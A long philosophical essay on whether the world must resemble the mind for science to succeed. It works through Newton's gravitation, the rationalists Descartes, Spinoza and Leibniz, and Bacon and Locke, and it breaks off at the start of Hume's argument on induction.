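# Must the World Work as Our Minds Do for Science to Be Possible?

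## What would it mean for the world to work as our minds do?

The comprehensibility of nature is an old problem in the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science. People study the world using concepts, habits of inference, a sense of which things are alike and, more recently, a great deal of mathematics. The world existed before any of these and does not appear to depend on them, yet astronomers can predict decades ahead where the Moon's shadow will fall. Philosophers since the Greeks have asked whether such success would be possible unless nature had something in common with the minds that study it, and they have disagreed about what that would be. In *Why is the universe comprehensible?*, the physicist Ian Durham (2020) quotes Einstein's remark that "[t]he eternally incomprehensible thing about the world is its comprehensibility".

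Put as an argument, the puzzle has three premises:

1. Science succeeds. Its predictions come true far more often than blind guessing would allow.
2. It could not succeed without a match between mind and world, meaning some agreement between how we think and how things are.
3. Nothing in the mind by itself guarantees a match.

If all three are true, then either something beyond the mind explains the match or nothing does.

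Two terms help explain the last premise. We know something *a priori* when we know it independently of experience, as we know that bachelors are unmarried. *Induction* is inference from cases we have observed to cases we have not. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* uses an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Bread of a certain look has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. Science relies on inferences like this everywhere, and a priori reasoning seems unable to justify them because, as Hume pointed out, we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes and the next loaf is poisonous. Whether induction therefore has to assume that nature is uniform is a separate dispute. Here it is enough that a mind could reason flawlessly and still be wrong about whether the next loaf will nourish us.

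Philosophers have given roughly five kinds of answer.

- Mind and world have a common source. A god who designed both could have fitted one to the other, or a single rational order could run through both.
- The mind imposes the order it finds. This was Immanuel Kant's answer to Hume: we have experience of objects only through concepts such as cause, which the mind supplies, so whatever we experience is bound to conform to them. Messina (2018), in *Looking for laws in all the wrong spaces*, examines a passage where Kant illustrates the idea by discussing how to derive a law of physics, the inverse-square law, from geometry.
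- Nature shaped the mind, through evolution or through learning, until the two fitted.
- We were lucky.
- Science needs no match. A theory might predict well without resembling anything. As Vlerick (2019), in *A cognitive perspective on scientific realism*, describes the dispute, realists hold that our best theories, or parts of them, correspond to the world, and anti-realists deny it.

Kant rejects premise 3 because he thinks the mind does guarantee a match, at least with the world as we experience it. Someone who thinks a theory can work without corresponding to anything rejects premise 2. Defenders of the other answers accept all the premises but disagree about where the match came from. Their explanations are compatible. For example, one could hold that we evolved an intuitive sense of how stones fall but arrived at quantum mechanics by luck.

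### Like known by like

An early form of premise 2 is the principle that like is known by like. Aristotle, in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*, fourth century BC), reports that nearly all his predecessors who defined the soul by its power of knowing had built it from the same elements as everything else, so that it could know everything else. The poet-philosopher Empedocles wrote that "by Earth we see Earth, by Water Water", and Plato, in the *Timaeus*, likewise made the soul out of the elements. Aristotle names one exception, Anaxagoras, for whom mind had nothing in common with anything, and complains that Anaxagoras never explained how such a mind could know. (He is not a neutral reporter. Curd, in *Empedocles on Sensation, Perception, and Thought*, finds no support in the surviving fragments for his claim that Empedocles took knowing and perceiving to be the same.)

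Aristotle raised good objections to the theory that like is known by like. Empedocles said that bone has eight parts, including two of water and four of fire. Even if earth in the soul knows earth outside it, and so on for the other elements, the soul would still not know bone, because bone is those elements *in that proportion*. The soul would also need to contain the proportion, or bone itself. Hair and sinew consist of earth, on this theory, yet they feel nothing, not even earth. If knowing is contact with the like, error should be contact with the unlike, unless whatever seems true is true. But someone who knows one of two contraries also knows the other, and someone who is mistaken about one is also mistaken about the other. Finally, a carpenter's straight rule tests curved edges as well as straight ones, so likeness to one contrary is enough for knowing both.

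Aristotle replaces shared ingredients with shared *form*, roughly the character or organisation that makes a thing the kind of thing it is. He says a sense takes in the form of its object without the matter, as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring without the iron or gold. Thought works similarly. When someone thinks of a stone, the stone's form is in the soul, not the stone itself. Before it thinks, the mind is not actually anything, and Aristotle compares it to a tablet with nothing yet written on it. He argues that it must be like this because a character of its own would interfere with taking in the forms of other things.

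Empedocles thought the mind must already be like things in order to know them, whereas Aristotle thought it becomes like them by knowing them, and beforehand needs only the ability to take on their forms. On Aristotle's view the match between mind and world is much less surprising, because it comes about through inquiry. But the mind's ability to take on forms still needs explaining, and so does the assumption that things have forms that minds can take on.

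### Four kinds of match in one law

Aristotle's point about bone also applies to the modern argument. Calling two things alike means little without saying in what respect, and an argument for one sort of likeness may not support the others. Four sorts matter here, and a single law can illustrate them all.

Isaac Newton's law of gravitation relates the pull *F* between two bodies to their masses *m* and *m′* and the distance *r* between them:

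F = G m m′ / r²

where G is a constant. Double the distance and the pull falls to a quarter; triple it and a ninth remains. The physicist Richard Feynman, in the 1964 lecture *The Law of Gravitation, an example of Physical Law*, goes through a test of it. The Moon is about sixty times as far from the Earth's centre as we are. Each second its path bends away from a straight line by a little over a twentieth of an inch. If the pull weakens with the square of the distance, an object at the Earth's surface should fall 60 × 60, or 3,600, times as far in a second, which comes to about sixteen feet. It does, as people already knew from Galileo's measurements.

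**Match of operation** would mean that nature's processes are like reasoning, so that causes work as reasons do. Does the Sun do anything like inferring? Does the Earth, as Feynman asks, look at the Sun, work out the inverse square of the distance and move accordingly? He thinks this is plainly no account of the machinery, and he describes a rival to show how little calculating the machinery might involve. Imagine that space is full of tiny particles flying in all directions, a few of which hit whatever they meet. The Sun blocks some of those that would have struck the Earth from its side, so the Earth receives more knocks from the far side and drifts inwards. The farther away the Sun, the smaller the patch of sky it blocks, in proportion to the inverse square of the distance. Out comes Newton's law, and nothing anywhere has squared a number. (The theory is false. A moving Earth would run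 into more particles in front than behind, and the drag would have stopped it long ago.)

A law can have the form of a calculation even if the process it describes doesn't calculate anything. The law's success doesn't settle whether the process calculates. In *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, Newton treated forces "not physically, but mathematically", and warned readers against taking words like "attraction" as an account of how anything acts.

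**Match of structure** is a weaker requirement. It holds when relations among our thoughts or symbols mirror relations among things, whatever the things themselves are like. The law of gravitation meets it, at least in its results, since the numbers stand to one another as the pulls and distances do. The case is less clear for the steps that lead to those results. In a second lecture, *The Relation of Mathematics to Physics*, Feynman states the law in three ways. In the first, each body pulls on the others across empty space. The second assigns a number, the potential, to every point in space, and fixes its value at the centre of a small ball from its average over the ball's surface and the mass inside. In the third, we calculate the average of a planet's kinetic energy minus its potential energy for every path it might take between two places in a given time, and the planet takes the path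 for which this average is least.

All three give exactly the same orbits. Their steps have almost nothing in common, so at most one of them could match what the planet goes through, and no observation of a Newtonian orbit can show which. The choice can still matter later. When Einstein revised the theory of gravitation, the field and least-path versions carried over neatly, but the version with instantaneous forces did not. The order of a proof is also an unreliable guide to what makes its conclusion true. Physicists can derive the conservation of angular momentum, a measure of rotation, from Newton's laws, yet it also holds inside atoms, where Newton's laws fail, so those laws can't be what makes it true there.

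**Match of kinds** concerns what the symbols stand for. It holds when the classes and similarities we notice are the ones on which nature's regularities depend. Many of our classes don't match nature in this way. In *Carving at the Joints*, in the London Review of Books, the philosopher A. W. Moore gives the example of the difference between mountains and hills, which comes from how we divide things up, not from the basic structure of the world. Do mass and distance reflect that structure any better?

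There is strong evidence that gravity depends on a body's mass. It might instead have depended on the body's surface, as Newton thought mechanical causes usually do, or on what the body was made of. Early in the twentieth century the Hungarian physicist Roland Eötvös tested whether the material matters, and Robert Dicke later did so more accurately. In Feynman's description of the method, a rod hangs from a fine fibre with a different material at each end. The Earth's motion round the Sun tends to throw each material outwards in proportion to its inertia, while the Sun's gravity pulls it inwards. If the balance between these effects differed for the two materials, the rod would twist. Experiments with sandalwood, lead, copper and polyethylene found no twist, to a precision of one part in ten billion.

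But if our kinds match nature's here, it is largely because physicists replaced the ones they started with. Anyone can tell wood from metal, but gravity accelerates both equally. Newton had to define mass before he could use it, and he told his readers to abstract from their senses when thinking about space and time. Even then the fit was imperfect. In Einstein's theory, gravity depends on energy as well as mass, so the Sun bends passing light.

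**Match of capacity** means that nature is simple enough, in the respects studied, for minds like ours to work out. As Durham observes, calling something comprehensible raises the question of who is to comprehend it, so this match is always relative to somebody. The law of gravitation fits on one line, but its consequences are often too complex for us to work out. Feynman's example is a globular cluster, a ball of stars all pulling on one another, whose individual motions nobody could follow. A short law can also be hard to find. Working from Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, Johannes Kepler at one stage had them moving in circles with the Sun off centre. He gave this up because one planet, probably Mars, was out of place by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He could then get to ellipses because the planets disturb one another only slightly. If we had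 lived inside a globular cluster, the same law would have held but been far harder to discover.

What he and Newton found was also only approximately right, as Mercury's orbit later made clear. Newton had allowed for this in a rule of method: treat what you infer by induction as "accurately or very nearly true" until new phenomena correct it. (Whether anyone had understood gravity by finding its law and not its cause was a matter of fierce dispute at the time.)

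### What "must" could mean

Suppose there is some match between the world and our minds, at least in structure, kinds and capacity. It doesn't follow that there had to be one. If a key has opened a door, it fits the lock, but it doesn't follow that any key had to fit. In the same way, "necessarily, if science succeeds, there is a match" can be true even if the match itself is an accident. People easily move from that claim to the claim that there had to be a match, partly because "must" has at least three senses here.

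In the strictest sense, something must be so only if logic requires it, meaning that denying it would be a contradiction. Few claims about nature seem to meet this standard, and Hume's example of the loaf is enough reason to doubt that the uniformity of nature does.

In a weaker sense, the world "must" be a certain way if anyone who inquires has to presuppose that it is. In *Has Science Established that the Cosmos is Physically Comprehensible?*, Maxwell (2012) arranges the assumptions of science in a hierarchy. The higher an assumption is, the less it asserts about the universe and the closer it comes to being a condition without which the pursuit of knowledge would be impossible. Maxwell thinks that scientists do not accept theories on evidence alone, and concludes that science has already established that the cosmos is physically comprehensible, to the extent that it can establish anything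 theoretical.

Transcendental arguments draw conclusions from what thought or experience requires. They face a well-known difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* traces to a 1968 article by Barry Stroud. For any claim that thinking supposedly requires, a sceptic can reply that thinking requires only that we *believe* the claim, and the belief may be false. Schüz (2023) calls this the substitution objection because it substitutes a necessary belief for the fact the argument needs. One defence compares mind and world to lungs and air. We can work out from how lungs work what air must be like for us to breathe it, without concluding that lungs make the air what it is. The comparison is fair up to a point, but breathing requires real air, not just the belief that there is air. The defence therefore works best for arguments that start from something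 that depends partly on the world, such as predictions that come true, and worst for those that start from how we have to think.

The remaining "must" is causal. Without some order in the world, minds would not have arisen, or would have learned nothing once they had. The physicist James Hartle argues for this in *Why Our Universe Is Comprehensible* (2016). Creatures that gather information and act on it can evolve and function only where there are regularities to exploit, so any universe that contains them is comprehensible to some extent. The argument's weakness is that this extent may be small. Hartle writes that the universe must be comprehensible "at least at the level necessary" for such creatures to function. That level includes ripe fruit, weather and the habits of predators, but not the inverse-square law, since animals survived for hundreds of millions of years without knowing it.

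## Did the rationalists show that nature follows reason?

Hartle's argument shows only that nature has as much order as animals need. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes, Baruch Spinoza and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to show much more. Historians call them rationalists because they thought reason could establish substantial truths about the world without help from the senses. All three thought they could prove that mind and nature have a common source, though they disagreed about what it was.

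### Descartes and the truthful God

In 1637 Descartes wrote that God had established certain laws in nature and impressed notions of them on our minds, so that anyone who reflects enough cannot doubt that everything in the world obeys them. He asked readers to imagine God creating matter for a new world, shaking it into chaos and leaving it to follow these laws. He thought the matter would sort itself into heavens, planets and comets like ours. He claimed to have derived the laws from God's perfection alone, and so expected them to hold in any world God might have made.

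If he was right, our minds match nature in both structure and kinds. Our ideas of size, shape and motion are the ones nature operates by, because the same creator is responsible for both. But a creator could also have given us false ideas. In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes worried that some god might have given him a nature that goes wrong even about two and three making five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* compares this doubt to learning that a calculator may be defective, which is enough to make you stop trusting all its results even if you haven't found a mistake in any of them.

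Descartes's answer begins with proofs that a perfect God exists. Such a God is no deceiver, since deceiving depends on some defect. Taken alone, this would prove too much, because we make mistakes all the time and God evidently lets us. So Descartes needed an account of error. The intellect puts something before us, he said, and the will assents to it or holds back. The will reaches further than the intellect, and we go wrong when we assent to what we don't properly understand. Those mistakes are our own fault. But we cannot hold back from what we perceive clearly and distinctly, and this gives him his argument:

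1. A perfect God made my mind.
2. While I perceive something clearly and distinctly, I cannot help assenting to it.
3. If it were false, the error would be God's fault and not mine.
4. A perfect God is never at fault.
5. So whatever I perceive clearly and distinctly is true.

The theologian Antoine Arnauld quickly objected that this reasoning is circular. God is supposed to guarantee that clear perceptions are true, but we are sure that God exists only because we perceive it clearly. We would therefore have to be sure that clear perceptions are true before we could be sure of God.

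Descartes's reply, in the exchanges that *The Cartesian Circle* collects, depends on the difference between perceiving and remembering. While we follow the proof that God exists, we can't doubt it, and we don't need a general rule that clear perceptions are true. We need the rule later, when we remember the conclusion but no longer have the proof in mind. Other critics had raised the case of an atheist doing geometry who is clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Descartes accepted that the atheist is aware of this, but denied that he has knowledge in the strict sense, because he has no answer if somebody later suggests that his mind goes wrong about the most evident things.

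Some readers would find it too quick to say that this answers the charge as Arnauld put it. Most specialists do accept that the rule is not a premise in the proof of God, but the next step raises a problem.

Once our attention drifts from the proof of God, we can doubt our minds again, and therefore the proof too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the thinker to Sisyphus, whose boulder rolled back down the hill each time he had nearly got it to the top. One could exempt the proof's premises from doubt, but it's hard to see why one of them, that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, should be safer than two and three making five.

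The most promising solution is probably an interpretation by the scholars Lex Newman and Alan Nelson. They suggest that with enough meditation, we no longer need a proof of God's existence, because it becomes as self-evident as the fact that two is even. The idea of a deceiving creator then no longer makes sense to us, so we can't use it to raise the doubt. Descartes did tell his readers to spend a great deal of time contemplating the perfect being for this purpose.

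Even if it works, it gives us only a mind that can't doubt itself, and such a mind could still be wrong. Descartes dismissed this worry, asking why, if our conviction is unshakeable, we should care that the thing might appear false to God or an angel. Anyone who wants to know whether nature follows reason should care. Here, as in the transcendental arguments that Stroud criticised, we have shown that a belief is unavoidable when we needed to show that it is true. The guarantee also holds only if God exists, and most readers of the *Meditations* have not been convinced by the proofs.

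### Spinoza's single order

Spinoza explained nature without a designer. In the *Ethics*, which his friends published after his death in 1677, he argues that there is only one substance, God or Nature, and that everything else is a modification of it, like a wrinkle in a rug. Thought and extension (being spread out in space) are two of its attributes, or basic natures. He modelled the book on Euclid, with definitions, axioms and proofs.

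The proposition that matters here, Part II, Proposition 7, is that ideas are ordered and connected in just the way that things are. Spinoza's proof is a single line, which appeals to an axiom from Part I: the knowledge of an effect depends on, and involves, the knowledge of its cause. With the missing steps put in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that A causes B, as a flame causes water to boil.
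2. By the axiom, the knowledge of B depends on the knowledge of A.
3. God has an idea of everything that follows from God's nature, and so has ideas of both A and B.
4. So the idea of B depends on the idea of A, as B itself depends on A.
5. The same holds for every link in every chain of causes.

Spinoza held that bodies cause only bodies and ideas only ideas, so the flame doesn't act on anyone's mind. On the usual reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* (2022) explains, even a menacing intention can't explain why someone shakes a fist. The order of bodies and the order of ideas agree because they are a single order, belonging to one substance and described in two ways.

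Spinoza believed that nature matches reason in how it operates as well as in its structure. His reasons appear in his treatment of causes. In Part I of the *Ethics* he argued that if two things have nothing in common, we can't understand one through the other, and *therefore* one can't cause the other. That follows only if a cause always makes its effect intelligible. He also demanded a "cause or reason" for the existence or non-existence of everything. A square circle doesn't exist because it would be a contradiction. If some triangle doesn't exist, the reason lies in the order of the physical world. Spinoza presented these as if they were the same sort of explanation. He also wrote that things follow from God's nature in the same way that the sum of a triangle's angles, two right angles, follows from the nature of a triangle.

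Spinoza treats causation as something like entailment. One claim *entails* another when it would be contradictory to accept the first and deny the second. On his view, if we had a complete idea of the flame and everything around it, we would find a contradiction in supposing that the water stayed cold.

The order in which we deduce things can differ from the order in which they cause one another. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the Sun, and we can equally well deduce the height from the shadow and the angle. But the pole helps to cause the shadow, not the reverse. Spinoza could reply that only the deduction from pole to shadow gives us *understanding*. That may be right, but then he is using the order of causes to decide what counts as understanding, so he can't also claim to have discovered that the two orders agree.

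The flagpole example also reveals a gap in the proof. By the axiom, where one thing causes another, the idea of the effect depends on the idea of the cause. For the two orders to be the same, ideas must also depend on one another only where there is a causal link. Most interpreters have thought the axiom implies this too. *The Relation between Conception and Causation in Spinoza's Metaphysics* argues that it doesn't, and that we should therefore rethink whether Spinoza was entitled to the doctrine.

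The axiom looks false in the everyday sense of "knowledge", since sailors knew about the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. Morrison (2014), in *Restricting Spinoza's Causal Axiom*, defends a narrower reading, partly to solve puzzles of interpretation. One could also take "knowledge" to mean complete understanding, which makes the axiom much more plausible, but then the proposition describes ideas as they are in an infinite intellect rather than in ours. Spinoza thought that a finite mind could never trace the endless series of causes behind a particular thing, and that we have only a "completely confused" knowledge even of our own bodies.

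He also held that there is an idea in God of every individual thing, including stones. So the order of ideas matches the order of things for a stone as much as for an astronomer, and the match can't explain why only the astronomer can predict an eclipse. If all ideas are ultimately God's, error is also hard to explain. Aristotle had made a similar complaint about the theory that like is known by like.

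### Leibniz: reasons, expression and harmony

Leibniz named the *principle of sufficient reason*, the claim that everything has a reason why it is so and not otherwise. He tied it to an account of truth. We ordinarily think, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* puts it, that "the sky is gray" is true if the thing called the sky is the colour called gray. Leibniz added that in any true statement the concept of the subject already contains the predicate. This is easy to accept for "bachelors are unmarried", but Leibniz also accepted it for "Caesar crossed the Rubicon". He thought that anyone who grasped the complete concept of Caesar would find in it both the crossing and the reason for it. But he also held that the analysis of such a concept never ends, and that only God can grasp it all at once.

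Leibniz thought that Caesar's concept must contain his crossing of the Rubicon, because otherwise nothing would make it true that he crossed rather than stayed put. But to rule that out, one must already accept that every truth has a reason. The success of science gives some independent support, though only for the claim that many things have reasons we can find. A scientist would not be very surprised if a few things had none.

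Leibniz's notion of *expression* is more useful, and it doesn't depend on any of this. In 1678 he said, roughly, that one thing expresses another when relations within the first correspond to relations within the second. A model expresses a machine, and the equation x² + y² = 25 expresses a circle of radius 5. The point (3, 4) satisfies the equation, since 9 + 16 = 25, and lies on the circle, while (4, 4) gives 32 and lies outside it. We can learn all about the circle from the equation, although nothing in the equation is round. Leibniz's definition describes match of structure more exactly than anyone had before, and it shows why we needn't share a thing's ingredients to know it, as Empedocles had thought we must.

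In a 1687 letter to Arnauld, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, Leibniz wrote that in perception a single indivisible being expresses what is material and dispersed among many things. In *New Essays* (written around 1704), he called the soul "a little world" and denied that external objects can act directly on it. He therefore had to explain how our perceptions still correspond to events.

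His answer was *pre-established harmony*. Imagine two clocks that always agree. Perhaps one drives the other, or a workman keeps adjusting them, or their maker built both so well that each keeps perfect time alone. Leibniz thought that souls and bodies agree in the last of these ways. Each follows its own laws, and God arranged at the creation that they would correspond. (Hume later borrowed the phrase for something much less grand, and Kant rejected the idea that our concepts were implanted to agree with nature.)

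The harmony would explain a match between mind and world, but it gives us no new evidence that there is one. If anything, it makes such evidence harder to find. A clock that nothing outside can influence would show the same time even if the other clock had stopped. Likewise, my perceptions would be the same even if there were no bodies for them to express. To rule this out, Leibniz has to rely on God's wisdom and goodness, much as Descartes relied on God's truthfulness.

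### Trying it on colliding bodies

Leibniz thought that a mistake in physics had kept Descartes from discovering the harmony. Descartes believed that the soul can't add motion to the world but can change the direction of existing motion. Leibniz said that if Descartes had known that the total direction of motion also stays constant, he would have seen that the soul can't change the direction in which bodies move either. Both men thought that the laws of motion had reasons behind them, and we can check what they derived.

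In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes argued that God always acts in the same way, and so preserves the quantity of motion he put in the world at the start. Descartes measured this quantity by multiplying each body's size by its speed. He also inferred from God's constancy that a moving body left to itself keeps moving, and that it moves in a straight line. These two inferences held up very well, and Newton later combined them in his first law of motion.

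Descartes's rules for collisions turned out badly. According to one of them, a smaller body can never move a larger one that is at rest, however fast it comes, but always bounces back. Suppose a body of size 2 moving at speed 6 hits a body of size 3. Descartes's quantity, size times speed, is 12 before the collision, and it's still 12 if the smaller body rebounds at speed 6 while the larger stays put. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics* discusses a further reason he gave in a letter of 1645. He held that a collision produces the smallest change that will suffice, and that reversing the smaller body's direction is a smaller change than also transferring some of its speed to the larger one.

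But a light ball does move a heavy one. If the two bodies are perfectly elastic and we take size as mass, the smaller rebounds at speed 1.2 and the larger moves off at 4.8. Descartes's quantity ignores direction, so it grows from 12 to 2 × 1.2 + 3 × 4.8 = 16.8. If we count motion to the left as negative, the total stays the same, at −2.4 + 14.4 = 12.

Descartes knew that experience often seemed to conflict with his rules, and he replied that they concern perfectly hard bodies isolated from everything else, which don't exist around us. That is a reasonable defence of an idealisation, but it doesn't solve another problem, which we can find without any experiment. Someone watching the same collision from a boat moving alongside the smaller body would see that body at rest and the larger one approaching it at speed 6. Descartes had a different rule for that case, in which the larger body carries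 the smaller one along with it. His rules therefore predict that the bodies will separate when the collision is described from the shore, but stay together when it is described from the boat. He could insist that one of them is *really* at rest, but he defined motion as a body's transfer from the bodies touching it, and this definition doesn't even settle whether two distant bodies are approaching each other.

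Descartes thought his rules of collision were so evident that they needed no proof, but some of them are false. If he perceived those rules clearly and distinctly, then clear and distinct perceptions can be false. He would have had to reply that he only seemed to perceive them that way. But then he couldn't tell real clear and distinct perceptions from apparent ones, so a guarantee that the real ones are true is of little use to a physicist.

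### What Leibniz needed from Galileo

Leibniz attacked Descartes's measure of motion in 1686, in a short paper whose title called the measure a memorable error. According to Fazio (2021), he was already denying in 1678 that quantity of motion measures force. By "force" he meant roughly a moving body's power to produce effects, such as raising a weight. He assumed that a falling body acquires just enough force to climb back to where it started, as a pendulum would if nothing resisted it. He also assumed that raising one pound four feet takes the same force as raising four pounds one foot, since you could raise the four pounds one at a time.

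So one pound that has fallen four feet should have the same force as four pounds that have fallen one foot. Galileo had found that a falling body's speed grows as the square root of the distance it has fallen. In suitable units, the one-pound body reaches speed 2 and the four-pound body reaches speed 1.

| Weight | Fall | Speed | Mass × speed | Mass × speed² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pound | 4 feet | 2 | 2 | 4 |
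| 4 pounds | 1 foot | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The forces are equal, and only mass times speed squared makes them equal. Physicists now use half this quantity and call it kinetic energy.

Suppose we used Descartes's measure anyway. The four-pound body, having fallen one foot, has a quantity of motion of 4. If it could pass all of this to a one-pound body, that body would have speed 4 and could climb sixteen feet. In coming down again, it could raise the four-pound body four feet, though that body had fallen only one. We could repeat this forever and get more out each time. Leibniz thought this absurd because he held that the full effect must equal its cause.

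This is probably the best example of a principle of reason contributing something substantial to physics. But the principle doesn't yield the square of the speed, which came from Galileo's work timing balls as they rolled down slopes. If speed grew as the *cube* root of the height, the same reasoning would have led Leibniz to mass times the cube of the speed. The principle implies that something stays equal, but we need to know how bodies fall to find out what.

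The argument may not even have refuted Descartes. In notes published in volume XIX of his *Oeuvres complètes*, Christiaan Huygens objected that Descartes had derived his law directly from God's immutability and, as far as Huygens knew, had never equated quantity of motion with force. If so, Leibniz had shown that the two are different, but it took collisions to show that Descartes's quantity isn't constant. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell pointed out that the constancy of the quantity of motion follows from the equality of action and reaction, which is right provided we count direction. In the collision above, mass times velocity stays at 12 and mass times speed squared stays at 72, so an unchanging God could have been preserving either quantity, both, or something nobody had thought of.

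Leibniz's principle was still a good guide. When two lumps of clay collide and stop, what he called force, mass times speed squared, seems to disappear. Leibniz held that it had passed into the clay's small parts, and *Leibniz and the First Law of Thermodynamics* (2024) presents him as a key precursor of the modern law that energy is never created or destroyed. But physicists did not have good evidence that total energy stays the same until the nineteenth century, when they measured how much heat a given amount of work produces.

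### Which premises carry the weight

If we grant their premises, the rationalists proved a lot. If there is a perfect God who would be to blame for our unavoidable errors, Descartes can trust his clear perceptions. If knowing an effect always requires knowing its cause, and ideas depend on one another in no other way, Spinoza can conclude that ideas and things follow a single order. If everything has a reason, Leibniz can conclude that a sufficiently great mind could understand the world completely. Neither Spinoza nor Leibniz establishes a match of capacity between nature and the human mind, since in both cases the mind that understands everything is God's.

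The rationalists' arguments depend on God's truthfulness, the axiom about knowing effects through causes, and the principle of sufficient reason. Each of these premises already assumes that reality is intelligible in nearly the sense under dispute. The arguments would help someone who accepted one of the premises but hadn't noticed what followed from it. But someone who seriously wondered whether nature follows reason would also wonder whether the premises are true, and the collision rules give some reason to.

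## Can a mind unlike nature learn from experience?

The rationalists thought mind and nature fit together because they have a common source. Francis Bacon, in *The New Organon* (1620), thought they fit badly. He compared the human understanding to "a false mirror", which mixes its own nature with the nature of things and so distorts them. Bacon and the British empiricists, who held that knowledge of nature comes from experience, therefore needed to explain how such a mind could learn anything.

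### Bacon's false mirror

Bacon called the mind's lasting sources of error *idols*. Some belong to individuals, and others come from the use of words or from philosophical systems, but the "Idols of the Tribe" come from human nature, so everybody has them. One is the tendency to assume that the world has more order than we find in it. For example, astronomers had insisted that the heavenly bodies move in perfect circles. Philosophers had added a sphere of fire to the three elements we can perceive, to make a neat set of four, and had set the ratio of the elements' densities at ten to one.

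People also tend to notice successes and overlook failures. Bacon tells of a man who was shown a picture in a temple of people who had made vows to the gods and then survived a shipwreck. When asked whether he now admitted the gods' power, the man asked where he could see a picture of the people who had made vows and drowned.

If we tend to see order whether or not it's there, then the fact that nature seems orderly to us is weak evidence that it is. But Bacon was not a sceptic. He said that sceptics attacked the authority of the senses and the understanding, while he meant to help both, as a compass helps an unsteady hand draw a circle. He even found it encouraging that the difficulty lay in the understanding and not in things, because we can change how we use our understanding.

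The help was a method of collecting and comparing instances, which Bacon tried out on heat. He wanted to find its "form", by which he meant the law that governs heat wherever it occurs. One table lists things that are hot, such as sunlight and flame. The next lists things that resemble them but aren't hot, such as moonlight. A third lists cases where the heat varies, as when an anvil grows hotter under the hammer. He then rejected anything that didn't come, go and vary with heat:

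- Heat isn't peculiar to the heavens, because there are fires underground.
- It isn't brightness, because boiling water is hot but doesn't shine.
- It isn't a substance that passes from one body to another, because red-hot iron heats other things without losing weight.

Bacon concluded that heat is a motion of a body's small particles, which push outward, meet resistance and so keep quivering. This is very close to the modern view that a body's heat is the random motion of its particles. He also distinguished heat in nature from heat as we feel it, since lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one. He had improved the match of kinds by replacing a human classification with one much nearer to nature's.

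Bacon also mistakenly thought that heat tends upwards, because a poker held from above a fire burns the hand much sooner than one held from the side or below. He was probably confusing heat with hot air, which does rise. More seriously, rejecting wrong answers leaves us with the right one only if we had already thought of it. Bacon saw part of this problem. He asked how exclusion could be accurate when we don't yet have sound notions of the things we are excluding, and admitted that some of his own notions were vague. He promised nine further aids to the understanding, but the book covers only the first.

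Ordinary language makes it harder to find better notions. Bacon complained that people call a thing "humid" if it spreads round other bodies, has no firm shape of its own, clings and wets, or melts easily. Flame is humid in one of these senses, and glass in another. He thought such words follow the divisions most obvious to ordinary people, and get in the way when someone tries to follow "the true divisions of nature".

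### Locke's gold

John Locke doubted that we could know nature's divisions. In *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he distinguished two meanings of the essence of gold. Its *nominal essence* is the idea we attach to the word, perhaps of a body that is yellow, heavy, malleable, easy to melt and able to withstand fire without wasting away. Its *real essence* is the hidden constitution of its parts, on which all these qualities depend. Locke compared us to a countryman who sees the hand of the Strasbourg clock move and hears the clock strike but knows nothing of its springs and wheels.

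Locke argued that we sort things by their nominal essences, since we don't know the real ones. Nominal essences differ from person to person. A child calls anything gold if it is yellow and shiny, while adults add weight and malleability, and some people add further qualities. Suppose we found a body with every quality of gold except malleability. Locke thought it would be gold to anyone whose idea of gold leaves malleability out, and not to anyone whose idea includes it. (He added that real gold is sometimes as brittle as glass.)

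Locke thought that nature limits how we can sort things. It makes many things alike, probably inside as well as outside, and nobody who wants to talk about real animals combines the voice of a sheep with the shape of a horse. But things resemble one another in many ways, and we choose which resemblances to name.

Scholars dispute whether Locke thought that nature also has kinds of its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* explains. He told his friend William Molyneux that the inner constitutions of things differ from one another whether we think of them or not. But he also pointed out that chemists often find two samples of antimony or sulphur behaving differently. If the samples had the same real essence, he argued, this would be as impossible as two circles having different properties. Lionel Shapiro argues that readers have missed a standard of perfection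 that Locke applied to our sorts. That would explain how Locke could call them imperfect while insisting that we make them.

Locke was too pessimistic about gold. Chemists now count an atom as gold if its nucleus contains 79 protons, and this number explains much about the qualities Locke listed. They found it by starting from how substances behave, much as Leibniz had hoped when he replied to Locke that outer features can stand in for an essence we don't know.

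But one of Locke's arguments survives this discovery. A watchmaker knows what is inside a watch, but knowing that some watches have four wheels and others five doesn't tell the watchmaker whether they are two kinds of watch or one. Similarly, atoms with the same number of protons can have different numbers of neutrons, and chemists usually class them together because chemical behaviour depends mostly on the protons. The differences exist in nature, but we choose which ones to classify by, according to the regularities we want to study, and a match of kinds requires no more than this.

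Before anyone knew about protons, people still expected the next lump of gold to melt like the last. Were they entitled to?

### Hume's argument

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume asked this about everything we learn from experience. He first argued that reason alone can't tell us what causes what. Adam, even with perfect reason, couldn't have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would drown him. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, we can suppose without contradiction that both will stop, or that the first will bounce straight back. If Hume was right, Descartes could not have discovered the rules of collision by reflecting on God's constancy. Spinoza would also have been wrong to think that a complete idea of the flame would make it contradictory for the water to stay cold.

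Hume then argued that we can't work out by reason what will happen, even with the help of experience. Suppose that bread has always nourished me, and I conclude that the next loaf will. Hume agreed that everyone reaches such conclusions, and was even willing to call them just. He wanted to know what argument leads to them.

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, so that it would be contradictory to accept the premises and deny the conclusion, or probable, meaning that it relies on experience.
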